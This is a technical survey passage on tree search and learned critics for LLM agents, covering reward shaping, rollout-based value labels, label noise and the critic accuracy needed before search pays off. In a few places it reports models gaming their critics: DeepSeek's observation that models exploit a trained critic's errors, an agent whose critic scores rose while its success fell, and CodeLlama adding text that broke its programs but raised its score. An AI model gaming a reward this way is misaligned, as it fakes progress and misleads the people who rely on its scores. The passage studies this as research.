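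With $\gamma = 1$, the rewards this formula adds along an unfinished path sum to the potential of its last state minus a constant. In MCTS, adding them up is therefore the same as using the potential as a value estimate for the leaf, so the search doesn't prefer a wandering path just because it collects more scores. Finished attempts that end with a potential of zero all get the same total added reward, which can't help the search choose between plans. The potential therefore guides the search only where the search cuts attempts short, and a bad potential can still mislead it there.

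*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse. Any other added reward, except one that only rescales the original, can change the best plan unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best behaviour.

The stage rewards in MCTS-Shaped nearly fit the form of potential-based shaping. The history is part of the state, so the total of the stage rewards earned so far can serve as the potential, and each stage is rewarded only once, so the agent can't earn more by looping. But the agent keeps the reward for clean data even if it later introduces missing values. The search also averages the rewards instead of adding them, so the proof doesn't apply directly.

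The depth penalty can also change the best plan, because it favours shorter solutions. Once the agent has fitted a model, trying a second one on the same path adds to the penalty but earns no new stage reward. This may be why the example run of MCTS-Shaped on the spaceship challenge fitted only one model and reached the 33rd percentile. Hierarchical MCTS has the same penalty but collects every solution to a stage, and its example run tried three types of model and reached the 63rd percentile. Each result comes from a single run, so luck may explain much of the difference.

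Potential-based rewards work in a hierarchical search. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives a car a higher potential the closer it is to a desired speed and lane. The reward for a manoeuvre of several steps equals the discounted sum of the rewards for its individual steps, so grouping steps into larger actions doesn't distort the reward.

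### A score computed from the state

Hand-written stages suit only tasks that all follow the same sequence. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents StateFactory, a method for computing a dense reward for many kinds of task without hand-written stages or a trained critic. After each action, a language model turns the observations into a list of objects with attributes, such as a potato that is hot and in the agent's hand. It describes the goal the same way and makes that description more specific as the agent finds the objects involved.

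A small text-embedding model, which represents the meaning of a phrase as a list of numbers, then compares the two descriptions. For each object $e_k$ in the goal, StateFactory looks for the best match $e_i$ in the current state:

$$\hat r_k = \max_i\; \mathrm{sim}(d_k, d_i)\cdot \psi(e_k, e_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(d_k, d_i)$ measures whether the two objects are the same kind of thing, and $\psi$ is the average similarity of their attributes. The state's score is the average of $\hat r_k$ over all goal objects. Suppose the goal is a hot potato on the dining table, and the agent is holding a hot potato. If the object and temperature match fully and the location has a similarity of 0.3, the score is 1 × (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. Putting the potato on the table raises the score to 1. Multiplying the two similarities keeps a hot mug on the table from scoring well.

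Shen and colleagues tested the scores on 2,454 recorded attempts from five text environments, including WebShop, Blocksworld and the simulated household AlfWorld. They measured the distance between the predicted and true rewards, which is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exactly opposite.

| Source of the reward | Trained on these environments | Average distance |
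|---|---|---|
| Share of steps taken so far | no | 0.540 |
| Prompted critic, Qwen3-14B with reasoning | no | 0.349 |
| Prompted critic, gpt-oss-20b | no | 0.322 |
| StateFactory, gpt-oss-20b | no | 0.297 |
| Trained critic | yes, all five | 0.282 |

StateFactory came close to the trained critic and had an 8% smaller error than a prompted critic using the same language model. It beat the prompted critic in three environments but did worse in Blocksworld and in TextWorld, a set of text adventures. StateFactory also depends on the model reasoning at some length. With low reasoning effort, its distance rose to 0.36, while the prompted critic's stayed at 0.324.

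The "true" rewards are a rough measure of progress. In successful attempts, each expert step counts as an equal share of the task. In one WebShop example, the shopper opens a product description and then clicks back to the product page, and each click raises the true reward by 0.2. A critic that gave no credit for the second click, because it only returns to the earlier page, would score as less accurate on this test.

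When an agent uses StateFactory to choose actions, the reward is the change in score minus a penalty for repetition. Apart from the penalty, the reward is a potential difference with $\gamma = 1$, as long as the goal description stays the same. Without a search tree, StateFactory raised ReAct's success rate from 34.33% to 55.97% on AlfWorld, from 85% to 93% on Blocksworld and from 22.63% to 35.03% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. Some of the gain may come from an extra prompt that shortlists three to five actions and warns against repeating failed ones. Shen and colleagues didn't test that prompt without the scores.

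The evidence for MCTS is much weaker. Shen and colleagues describe a single episode and give no success rate. They combined StateFactory with a language model that simulates AlfWorld, and looked only one step ahead so that simulation errors wouldn't build up. The agent had to look at a CD under a desk lamp. Its score rose by 0.29 when it found the CD, by 0.22 when it turned on the lamp and by 0.12 when it picked up the CD. It completed the task in 13 actions, but could probably have finished in four if it had taken the CD on its first visit to the desk instead of having to go back for it.

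## Critics trained on the outcomes of earlier searches

In Shen and colleagues' comparison, a trained critic had the smallest error. Training such a critic requires many scored states, which designers usually get by letting an agent make many attempts and working backwards from the results. The compute-intensive rollouts then take place before the agent goes into use, and scoring a state at test time takes a single model call.

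AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from the outcomes of finished games. TS-LLM (2023) applied the idea to language models, using a learned value function to guide a tree search over text. ReST-MCTS* (2024) used search trees to produce training data for both the critic and the model that writes the solutions, then repeated the search and training.

### How outcomes become labels

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure. They first trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on expert demonstrations for a quarter of their practice tasks, so that it would succeed often enough to produce useful data. On each of the other tasks, this agent built a search tree over 40 iterations. Each iteration selected a leaf with a variant of UCT, sampled five actions, merged identical ones, and played one rollout from each new state to the end of the task. The search then averaged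 the results back up the tree. One task could therefore take up to 200 rollouts.

The average stored at a state becomes its label $V(s_t)$. Xia and colleagues discard states with fewer than three visits and train a second copy of Llama-3-8B to predict the remaining labels, by minimising the squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\hat V(s_t) - V(s_t)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction and $N$ is the number of labelled states.

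Suppose a shopping agent has reached the product page for a blue kettle, and the tree contains four rollouts from there. Two start by choosing a size, and both succeed. The other two start by going back to the search results, and one succeeds. The label is 1.0 for the state after choosing a size, 0.5 for the state after going back, and 0.75 for the kettle page. If the critic predicts 0.60 for the kettle page, its squared error is 0.0225, and training pushes the prediction up.

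The label of 0.75 is a rough estimate. If the agent's true chance of success from the kettle page were 50%, four independent rollouts would still produce at least three successes 31% of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats such labels as binomial, like the share of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. The binomial model also gives the chance of ranking two states correctly, which the table shows for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time from state A and 40% from state B.

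| Rollouts from each state | A gets the higher label | Equal labels | B gets the higher label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 3 | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 8 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| 30 | 93% | 3% | 4% |

With three rollouts per state, A gets the higher label only about half the time. Getting precise labels takes a lot of computation because every step needs its own rollouts. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that eight rollouts for each step of a ten-step solution add up to 80.

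A critic can be more accurate than its labels, because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average label of the states the critic can't distinguish. If three similar kettle pages have labels of 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00, the best single prediction for them is 0.67. With enough similar states, random errors in the labels cancel out, so many crude labels can be as useful as a few precise ones.

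### Errors that don't cancel out

The search itself can introduce errors that push many labels in the same direction, and more data doesn't remove them. Suppose a state has one action that always succeeds and four that always fail. An agent that picks among them at random succeeds 20% of the time. UCT soon favours the good action, and if it makes 8 of 12 visits there, the label is 0.67. That is a reasonable forecast for an agent that will search again from this state, but far too high for one that acts without searching.

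Labels also depend on which model generates the rollouts. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in mathematics in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. A capable model can make a mistake, notice it later and still reach the right answer, so the mistaken step gets a good label. A correct step can get a bad label because a weak model fails later.

Labels from seven models agreed with human judgments of each step only 61 to 67% of the time. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 63%. These were "hard" labels, which count a step as correct if at least one rollout succeeds. Hard labels are especially likely to count mistakes as correct. If the model recovers from a given mistake in 10% of rollouts, a hard label based on eight rollouts will count that mistake as correct 57% of the time.

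Whether such a label is wrong depends on its purpose. A process reward model that checks reasoning should mark the mistaken step as incorrect. A search needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to succeed from that step, so a high value is accurate if the agent usually recovers. Even for search, a hard label overstates the chance of success, because a step with a 10% chance gets a score of 1 more often than not.

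Xie and colleagues used a language model to find rollouts that succeeded only by correcting the step in question, and counted those as failures. They then retrained the critic several times, replacing labels that differed greatly from its predictions. The table shows how often each critic chose a solution with the right answer from among eight, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
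|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 72.7% |
| Critic trained on the raw labels | 71.5% |
| Critic trained on the filtered labels | 74.7% |
| Critic trained on filtered and revised labels | 75.9% |
| Most common answer, no critic | 75.8% |

The critic trained on raw labels did worse than not selecting among the eight answers. Cleaning the labels raised its score by more than four points, but only to the level of a simple vote among those answers.

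Ding and colleagues use a correction that takes less compute. They divide the model's success rate after a step by its success rate from the start of the question, and cap the result at 1. If a weak model solves the question 25% of the time from the start and 20% after the step, the corrected label is 0.8. A strong model with rates of 80% and 64% gets the same label. This makes labels from different models more comparable, although dividing by a small success rate magnifies random error.

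### Three critics on nine agent tasks

Xia and colleagues compared three kinds of critic, all based on Llama-3-8B. They trained the explicit critic, which learns from tree labels as described above, on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

The implicit critic doesn't need labels for individual steps. It learns from the final rewards of 16 complete attempts per task, and its score for an action is

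$$r = \beta\,(\ln p_{\text{new}} - \ln p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability of the action under the model after this training, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.05. An action scores well if training made it more likely. If its probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the score is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035.

The judge is an untrained model with a prompt that shows it all the candidate attempts and asks for the best one.

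At test time, the agent makes five complete attempts and submits the one the critic ranks highest. The explicit critic can also guide a beam search, which starts with 25 possible actions, keeps the five best partial attempts and samples five next actions from each. The agent in this comparison was the original Llama-3-8B, without the training on demonstrations. Most scores in the table measure the percentage of the task completed.

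| Task | One attempt | Judge, best of 5 | Implicit, best of 5 | Explicit, best of 5 | Explicit, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (trained) | 57.8 | 55.6 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| ALFWorld (trained) | 51.1 | 59.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| SciWorld (trained) | 48.5 | 29.3 | 35.4 | 50.1 | 51.7 |
| BabyAI | 52.1 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Jericho | 22.5 | 20.3 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
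| PDDL | 37.7 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 33.3 | 41.4 |
| Maze | 52.0 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
| ToolQuery | 76.1 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| ToolOperation | 41.6 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 43.9 | 40.6 |
| Overall | 52.7 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 61.5 | 63.3 |

The explicit critic raised the overall score by 8.8 points. Having five attempts doesn't explain the gain, because the judge also had five and scored slightly lower than a single attempt. The critic's nine-point lead over the judge is a better measure of what the training added, at least for a judge this small. Xia and colleagues didn't test a stronger judge in this role.

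Weighted by the number of test cases, the explicit critic gained about eight points on the trained tasks and ten on the unseen ones, but most of the gain on unseen tasks came from just two of them. About two-thirds came from BabyAI, in which an agent carries out instructions in a simulated space, much as in ALFWorld and SciWorld. Most of the rest came from Maze, which has only 25 test cases. On the PDDL planning games, using this critic to choose among five attempts gave worse results than making one attempt. The implicit critic and the judge both gained only about two points on the unseen tasks, so training on final rewards had no visible benefit over using an untrained judge on those tasks.

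Beam search raised scores by almost three points on the trained tasks but, on average, did not improve them on the unseen ones. This makes sense if the critic can pick out a good finished attempt in a new environment but can't yet score single steps there accurately.

The critic also did well without the result of the latest action in its input. Adding this result raised the overall score only from 61.5 to 62.0. Xia and colleagues ran this test on complete attempts, where the missing result is only the last of many. A search that scores every step would depend more on the latest result, so the small gain is weak evidence against the case in LATS for executing an action before scoring it.

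### Learning to rank actions instead of predicting values

In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (AAAI 2025), Zhai, Yang and colleagues also take their training data from search trees. A Q-value is the expected return after taking a particular action in a particular state. They doubted that 30 iterations of MCTS could estimate Q-values accurately, but thought 30 would be enough to tell good actions from bad ones.

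They therefore take the best attempt in each finished tree and pair the action at every step with the lowest-valued alternative from the same state. A small model, Phi-1.5, learns to prefer the better action in each pair through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred text relative to rejected text. The score is a log ratio of probabilities, as in the implicit critic above, but the training compares individual steps instead of whole attempts.

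Pairing the best path with the lowest-valued alternative avoids many of the close comparisons in the earlier table. Some noise remains, since the lowest of several rough estimates may be low by chance. On new pairs, the critic picked the better action 83% of the time on WebShop and 67% on HotPotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the rewards, because WebShop gives partial credit and HotPotQA only marks an answer right or wrong. Xia and colleagues suggest a similar reason why a critic trained only on ALFWorld, which has pass-or-fail outcomes, did worse than critics trained on WebShop or SciWorld. Even when the labels come from a tree search, a more detailed final reward seems to improve them.

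When acting, the agent samples five actions at each step and executes the one with the highest score. It never has to return to an earlier state, so the method also works where actions can't be undone. The table shows average rewards on 100 test tasks per benchmark. All the agents used the same critics, which were trained on data that Phi-3-mini collected.

| Agent | WebShop alone | WebShop with critic | HotPotQA alone | HotPotQA with critic |
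|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Phi-3-mini gained the most, and with the critic it beat GPT-4-turbo working alone on WebShop. It also scored higher than the best of its own five complete attempts, selected by true reward (0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotPotQA). It led by only one question on HotPotQA, but selecting by true reward gave the five attempts an advantage.

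About a third of Phi-3-mini's gain on WebShop depended on training with individual steps. A critic trained on pairs of whole attempts reached 0.50 instead of 0.61. On HotPotQA, training on fewer than 400 pairs from about 250 tasks was enough for a large improvement.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

These gains contrast with a well-known negative report. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, lists process reward models and MCTS among the approaches that failed early in the project.

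The report gives three reasons against process reward models. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, once a trained critic supplies the reward, the model learns to exploit the critic's errors. The critic then needs retraining, which takes more computation and complicates the process.

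DeepSeek wanted to use MCTS to repeat AlphaZero's cycle, in which search produces better data, the data improves both the model and the critic, and both are used in the next search. Because text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, DeepSeek limited the number of extensions per node. This could trap the search in a local optimum, where every nearby alternative looks worse. The value model guides every step of the search, but it was hard to train well, which made steady improvement difficult.

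*DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for these attempts and warns that they don't show the methods can't work. The attempts failed to train a better model at large scale, but the paper accepts that a process reward model can rank finished answers or guide a search, and that MCTS with a pre-trained value model can improve results at test time. In the two agent papers above, the agent stays unchanged while the critic guides it, so they don't contradict DeepSeek's result. Steps are also easier to define in those papers, because an agent's actions divide the task naturally.

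Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the most direct reply in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, working on mathematics with smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. They avoided defining steps by cutting solutions at random points. For each problem, they took 14 solutions, cut each at four places and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish the solution once from every cut. This gave 56 labels per problem and about 2.5 million in all. Labels from a single rollout are noisy, but they relied on having many of them instead of making each one precise.

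The critic then guided a beam search that compares blocks of 4,096 tokens. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a budget of 256 solutions, taking the most common answer scored 39.7% on four sets of competition problems. Weighting the votes by the critic's scores raised this to 43.2%, and adding the search raised it to 45.7%. More than half of the gain came from using the critic on finished solutions, a use DeepSeek had already considered reasonable. Smaller blocks made the search worse, even though they let the critic score more often.

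Agent research also supports DeepSeek's concern about training against a critic. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent trained against a critic that had been trained on 10,000 rollouts. The critic's scores kept rising, but the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. Using several critics trained on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together. According to the paper, the likely causes were too few rollouts and an agent that had moved too far from the behaviour in the critic's training data.

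### When the critic's data no longer fits the agent

A critic trained on rollouts predicts how well the agent that produced them would do. *BRACE* (2026) explains this for reinforcement learning in which the critic's data comes from slightly older versions of the model. Minimising squared error on this data trains the critic to estimate the value of the old policy (the agent's way of choosing actions), but the training requires the value of the new one. The mismatch is largest for early decisions, because the differences between the policies build up over the remaining steps.

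If an agent's success rate per step rises from 70% to 90%, and every step has to succeed, a critic trained on the old agent's outcomes underestimates the new agent's chance of success by a factor of 1.7 with two steps left and by a factor of 12 with ten steps left. That may do little harm if it underestimates all the alternatives equally, but the ranking changes when the agent improves at some things and not at others. Suppose one shop requires a complicated form, which the old agent completed 20% of the time and the new agent completes 90% of the time. A second shop has no form, and both agents succeed there 60% of the time. The old critic scores the shops 0.2 and 0.6, so the search favors the second shop, where the new agent is less likely to succeed.

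A search can cause a similar problem without any change in the agent. It tries unusual actions and can reach states that were rare or absent in the training data, where the critic's scores may be badly wrong. A wider search has more chances to find a score that is too high. Training the critic on states from search trees helps because those trees already contain some unusual branches, but only for the kinds of task and search that produced the trees.

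The effect of a mismatch between a critic's training data and the agent it guides varies a good deal. On WebShop, the explicit critic of Xia and colleagues added 9.6 points for the fine-tuned agent that had produced its training data, and 4.6 for the original Llama-3-8B. Yet the same critic raised Llama-3-70B's overall score by 12.6 points, the largest overall gain among the models without the fine-tuning. It also raised Qwen2.5-14B's overall score, by 7.2 points, but reduced that model's ToolQuery score from 80.0 to 48.3. The paper doesn't explain this drop.

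The results of Zhai and colleagues also suggest that a critic helps an agent slightly less when it is trained on another model's data. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.44 on HotPotQA with a critic trained on Phi-3-mini's data and 0.46 with one trained on its own, a difference of two questions. Zhai and colleagues attribute the stronger agents' smaller gains to unfamiliar actions, but those agents also had less room to improve. On WebShop, all four agents ended between 0.60 and 0.64 despite very different starting points, so the critic's accuracy may have limited their scores.

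In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the critic's advantage over taking the most common answer fell from 6.0 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.4 points with the 14-billion-parameter model. On one of the four problem sets, the larger model did 7.4 points worse with the critic. Wang and colleagues think the larger model's solutions may differ too much from the critic's training data, although the larger model also had a quarter of the search budget. They expect critics to need retraining as models improve but consider this practical because the labels take few resources to produce. DeepSeek counted the same retraining as a reason to give up on process reward models. The two views differ partly because a critic for a finished agent needs new data when someone replaces the agent, whereas a critic used in training has to keep up with an agent that changes at every update.

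Some methods update the critic continually. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes PRIME, which trains its process reward model on fresh attempts and their outcomes as the main model learns. Other methods use critics that cope better with change. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared critics that generate text to reach a value with standard critics that output a number directly. The generative critics had a modest advantage on familiar data, but the advantage grew as the data became less familiar. Their error was more than 50% lower on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In *$V_0$* (2026), the critic takes information about the current model's abilities as input, so one critic can serve many models without retraining. But it estimates the value only at the start of a task, and a tree search also needs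 values for intermediate states.

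## How accurate a critic must be before tree search pays

Critics lose accuracy when the agent changes, and even a freshly trained one makes mistakes. A designer therefore needs to know how many mistakes tree search can tolerate before a simpler method would do better. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested this by simulating critics whose accuracy they could set. The absolute scores are out of date, since CodeLlama-13B wrote all the programs and the strongest language-model critic was GPT-4-Turbo. The results from the simulated critics have aged better because those critics relied on known answers instead of a language model.

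### Critics with adjustable accuracy

For Spider and Bird, two collections of questions about databases, the agent wrote queries in SQL, the standard database language. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it wrote short Python programs. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to use a critic:

- Re-ranking samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the score passes 0.99 or fails to improve three times in a row.
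- Tree search builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It takes the highest-scoring partial program, samples next steps, has the model complete each one, and gives each step the best score among its completions.

The simulated critic starts from an oracle score $s$ that uses the right answer. On GSM8K, $s$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. On the SQL tasks, it measures how far the query's output overlaps with the output of the reference query, so a partly right query gets partial credit. The critic then returns

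$$\hat{s} = \begin{cases} s & \text{with probability } \tau \\ 1-s & \text{with probability } 1-\tau \end{cases}$$

Chen and colleagues describe $\tau$ as an upper limit on the critic's accuracy. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.9 and the critic compares a correct program ($s = 1$) with a wrong one ($s = 0$). In 81% of cases neither score flips, and the correct program scores higher. In 18% one score flips, which produces a tie, and in 1% both flip. The critic's accuracy is 81% if ties count as errors, and 90% if a coin toss settles them.

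### Where tree search overtakes the simpler methods

At accuracy settings of 0.8 or below, tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction. At 0.9 its performance rose sharply and it began to overtake them. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the critic was perfect. On the SQL tasks, all three methods needed a setting of about 0.8 to beat the program the model writes without a critic.

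Critic errors probably hurt tree search more than re-ranking because tree search gives each step the score of its best completion. If a bad step has five completions that should all score zero, the chance that the critic gives at least one of them full marks is 41% at an accuracy setting of 0.9 and 67% at 0.8. This can happen at every step of a tree search, whereas re-ranking carries a similar risk only once per question.

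Even with a perfect critic, tree search beat re-ranking by a statistically significant margin only on Spider (76.2% against 71.0%). It scored 29.3% against 27.0% on Bird and 73.0% against 64.1% on GSM8K, but it was so slow on GSM8K that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 problems.

Chen and colleagues report that tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods, mainly because it completes so many partial programs. With language models as critics on Bird, it took 15 to 23 times as long as re-ranking but only 3 to 10 times as long as iterative correction. Using one of the best critics, tree search took 266 seconds per question, iterative correction 85 and re-ranking 16. Re-ranking could have sampled about 80 programs instead of five in the time tree search took, but they didn't run that comparison.

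### Ties at zero under a perfect checker

With the perfect critic on Bird, iterative correction solved 98 of 300 questions and tree search solved 88, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.15$). Iterative correction solved 25 questions that tree search missed. In 12 of those, the sparse reward gave several partial programs the same score, and tree search picked a wrong one. Chen and colleagues say this is a problem especially in the early stages, when the search hasn't yet found a correct program and every step has a score of zero.

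These ties occurred even though the oracle gives partial credit for overlapping output, so a strict pass-or-fail reward would probably have caused more. The search also has no bonus for rarely visited branches. UCT, which has one, would at least have visited the tied steps in turn. Ties affect iterative correction less because it revises complete programs and never has to choose between unfinished ones.

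A mediocre critic might have helped in these 12 cases. When the checker scores every step zero, any critic that is right more often than chance is better than choosing arbitrarily. The critic could do little harm if the search used it only to break ties and the checker's scores determined which program to return.

### Real critics with and without execution feedback

For the real critics, Chen and colleagues asked a language model whether a program was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They measured pairwise accuracy, which is how often the critic scores a correct program above a wrong one for the same question. GPT-4-Turbo reached 76.5% on Spider, 76.2% on Bird and 93.8% on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B scored 49.4% on Bird, which is no better than guessing.

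In half of 50 sampled mistakes on Bird, CodeLlama had preferred a query that didn't run. Chen and colleagues therefore gave a score of zero to any program that failed to run, and showed the critic the output of the others. The first change raised CodeLlama's accuracy on Bird from 49.4% to 78.8%, and the second raised it to 79.6%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 90.0% on Spider and from 64.3% to 89.2% on Bird. The gain on GSM8K was smaller (72.1% to 76.5%), probably because a program with the wrong arithmetic usually runs. These results are more direct evidence for scoring an action after executing it than anything in the LATS experiments.

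The table shows how many questions the agent then got right. Without a critic, it got 62.3% on Spider and 16.0% on Bird.

| Task | Critic | Pairwise accuracy | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| Spider | GPT-3.5 with execution feedback | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Spider | Fine-tuned CodeLlama with execution feedback | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
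| Spider | Oracle | perfect | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Bird | GPT-3.5 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| Bird | GPT-3.5 with execution feedback | 89.2% | 22.3% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Bird | Fine-tuned CodeLlama with execution feedback | 85.1% | 23.7% | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| Bird | Oracle | perfect | 27.0% | 32.7% | 29.3% |

No real critic gave tree search a significant lead over re-ranking, not even one that was 90.0% accurate on Spider. Only GPT-4-Turbo, with 93.8% on GSM8K, scored clearly above the threshold, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the searches because of its cost.

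Re-ranking solved some questions that tree search missed with the fine-tuned critic. On Spider, the critic scored a wrong program above the right one in 17 of these 28 cases, and the search never found the right program in the other 11. On Bird, each cause accounted for 12 cases. Once a wrong partial program got a high score, the search tended to commit to it.

### How far the 90% figure carries

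The simulated critic makes random errors, while a real critic can make the same mistake every time, and the agent may learn to trigger it. On GSM8K, CodeLlama often added a plain-English explanation when asked to correct its program. The program no longer ran, but the explanation shared words with the problem, and the critic's score went up. Iterative correction with this critic got 10.2% of the problems right, compared with 39.4% without a critic. A simulated critic with the same average accuracy would have rewarded this mistake less consistently.

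Pairwise accuracy also depends on which attempts the critic compares. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied a GSM8K checker that tests one of two conditions for success, whether the model put its final answer in a box. They measured how often it scored a success above a failure, counting ties as half. If a share $q$ of the failures has the box, a perfect box checker scores $1 - q/2$, because it can't tell those failures from successes. As training improved the model, $q$ rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and the checker's measured accuracy fell from 92% to 51%, even though it could still recognise a missing box almost perfectly.

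The check for programs that don't run has the same limitation. It helped a great deal because CodeLlama wrote many such programs. With a newer model that rarely writes them, the check would distinguish between the programs in far fewer pairs.

The programs in these tests are short, and it isn't clear whether longer tasks require a more accurate critic or allow a less accurate one. In a 20-step task, five complete attempts may all fail. Re-ranking then has no successful attempt to select, so tree search could be worthwhile with a weaker critic. But the search has to make more correct choices, and its critic usually has to judge unfinished attempts. In *ML-Tool-Bench*, the long histories of such attempts made the scores inconsistent. Chen and colleagues completed every partial program partly because language models had struggled to judge unfinished ones in early tests.

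Their search also keeps each step's best score instead of the average, and stops once it has a complete program in memory. Standard MCTS averages scores, so it might tolerate more random errors.

Koh and colleagues' VisualWebArena results suggest that the threshold can be well below 90%, since their tree search beat using the same GPT-4o critic to choose among complete attempts. They didn't measure the critic's accuracy, but *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of 1,302 web-agent attempts with human labels, gives a rough idea of it. Of the VisualWebArena attempts that one GPT-4o judge called successful, 37% were failures. Koh and colleagues' critic averaged 20 verdicts, which presumably made it more accurate than that judge, though it seems unlikely to have reached 90%.

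### Newer judges of finished attempts

On phone tasks, current models can judge finished attempts about as accurately as the simulation requires. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 attempts and had people label each one a success or failure. The best judge, GPT-5-mini with 16 screenshots per attempt, agreed with the labels 91.2% of the time. A judge that is right on 91% of successes and 91% of failures makes comparisons like those of the simulated critic at $\tau = 0.91$. Two human annotators agreed only 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences, so some of the labels are uncertain.

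The choice of model matters, since the same simple judging method scored between 84.9% and 90.9% with five different models. On the hardest cases, one model mostly rejected successes and another mostly accepted failures. Accepting failures is worse for a search that stops at the first attempt with a high score.

Explicit criteria make judging easier. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a language model checked 100 phone-agent attempts against written lists of requirements and agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the individual requirements.

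Judging is harder in other domains. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 attempts at web research, data management and office tasks. It reports F1, which combines the share of accepted attempts that succeeded with the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted. The best model without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75. A judge that accepted everything would score 67 on a set split evenly between successes and failures. Letting the judge inspect files, databases or web pages raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77 and GPT-5-mini from 59 to 72, much as running the programs had helped Chen and colleagues' critics.

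Even a benchmark's own success check can be less accurate than a perfect oracle. According to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), the rule-based checks in *AgentRewardBench* recognised only 55.9% of the attempts that people considered successful, and OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 47.8%.

### Newer judges of single steps

A tree search mostly has to compare unfinished attempts, and current models are worse at this than at comparing finished ones. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol's labels with human labels for each step of 305 long computer tasks. It scored the model by F1 averaged over the "yes" and "no" labels, which isn't directly comparable with pairwise accuracy.

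| Question about a step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Does it complete the current subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Does it make progress on the subgoal? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal feasible at this point? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The model identified completed subgoals almost as well as a person did, which supports giving credit for milestones. But it often missed dead ends. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases and the model in only 5.1%, so a search with this critic would keep exploring some hopeless branches. The model also judged each attempt with the later steps in view, which are not available to a critic guiding a search.

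In *WebArbiter*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure as Chen and colleagues to single actions on websites. Their benchmark contains 1,150 decisions, each with one correct action and four wrong ones. As in *Web-Shepherd*, they also let a critic choose among five actions that GPT-4o-mini proposed at each step.

| Critic | Correct action beats one wrong action | Correct action beats all four | Task success with this critic |
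|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6% | 56.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 82.1% | 65.5% | not tested |
| Web-Shepherd (8B) | 64.3% | 43.3% | 34.3% |
| WebArbiter (7B) | 89.2% | 74.6% | 40.5% |

The trained critic WebArbiter averaged close to 90% accuracy. It reached 97.1% on Mind2Web, the source of its training data, but only 82 to 89% on the other three sets of websites. The strongest general model in this comparison, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so newer general models may do better.

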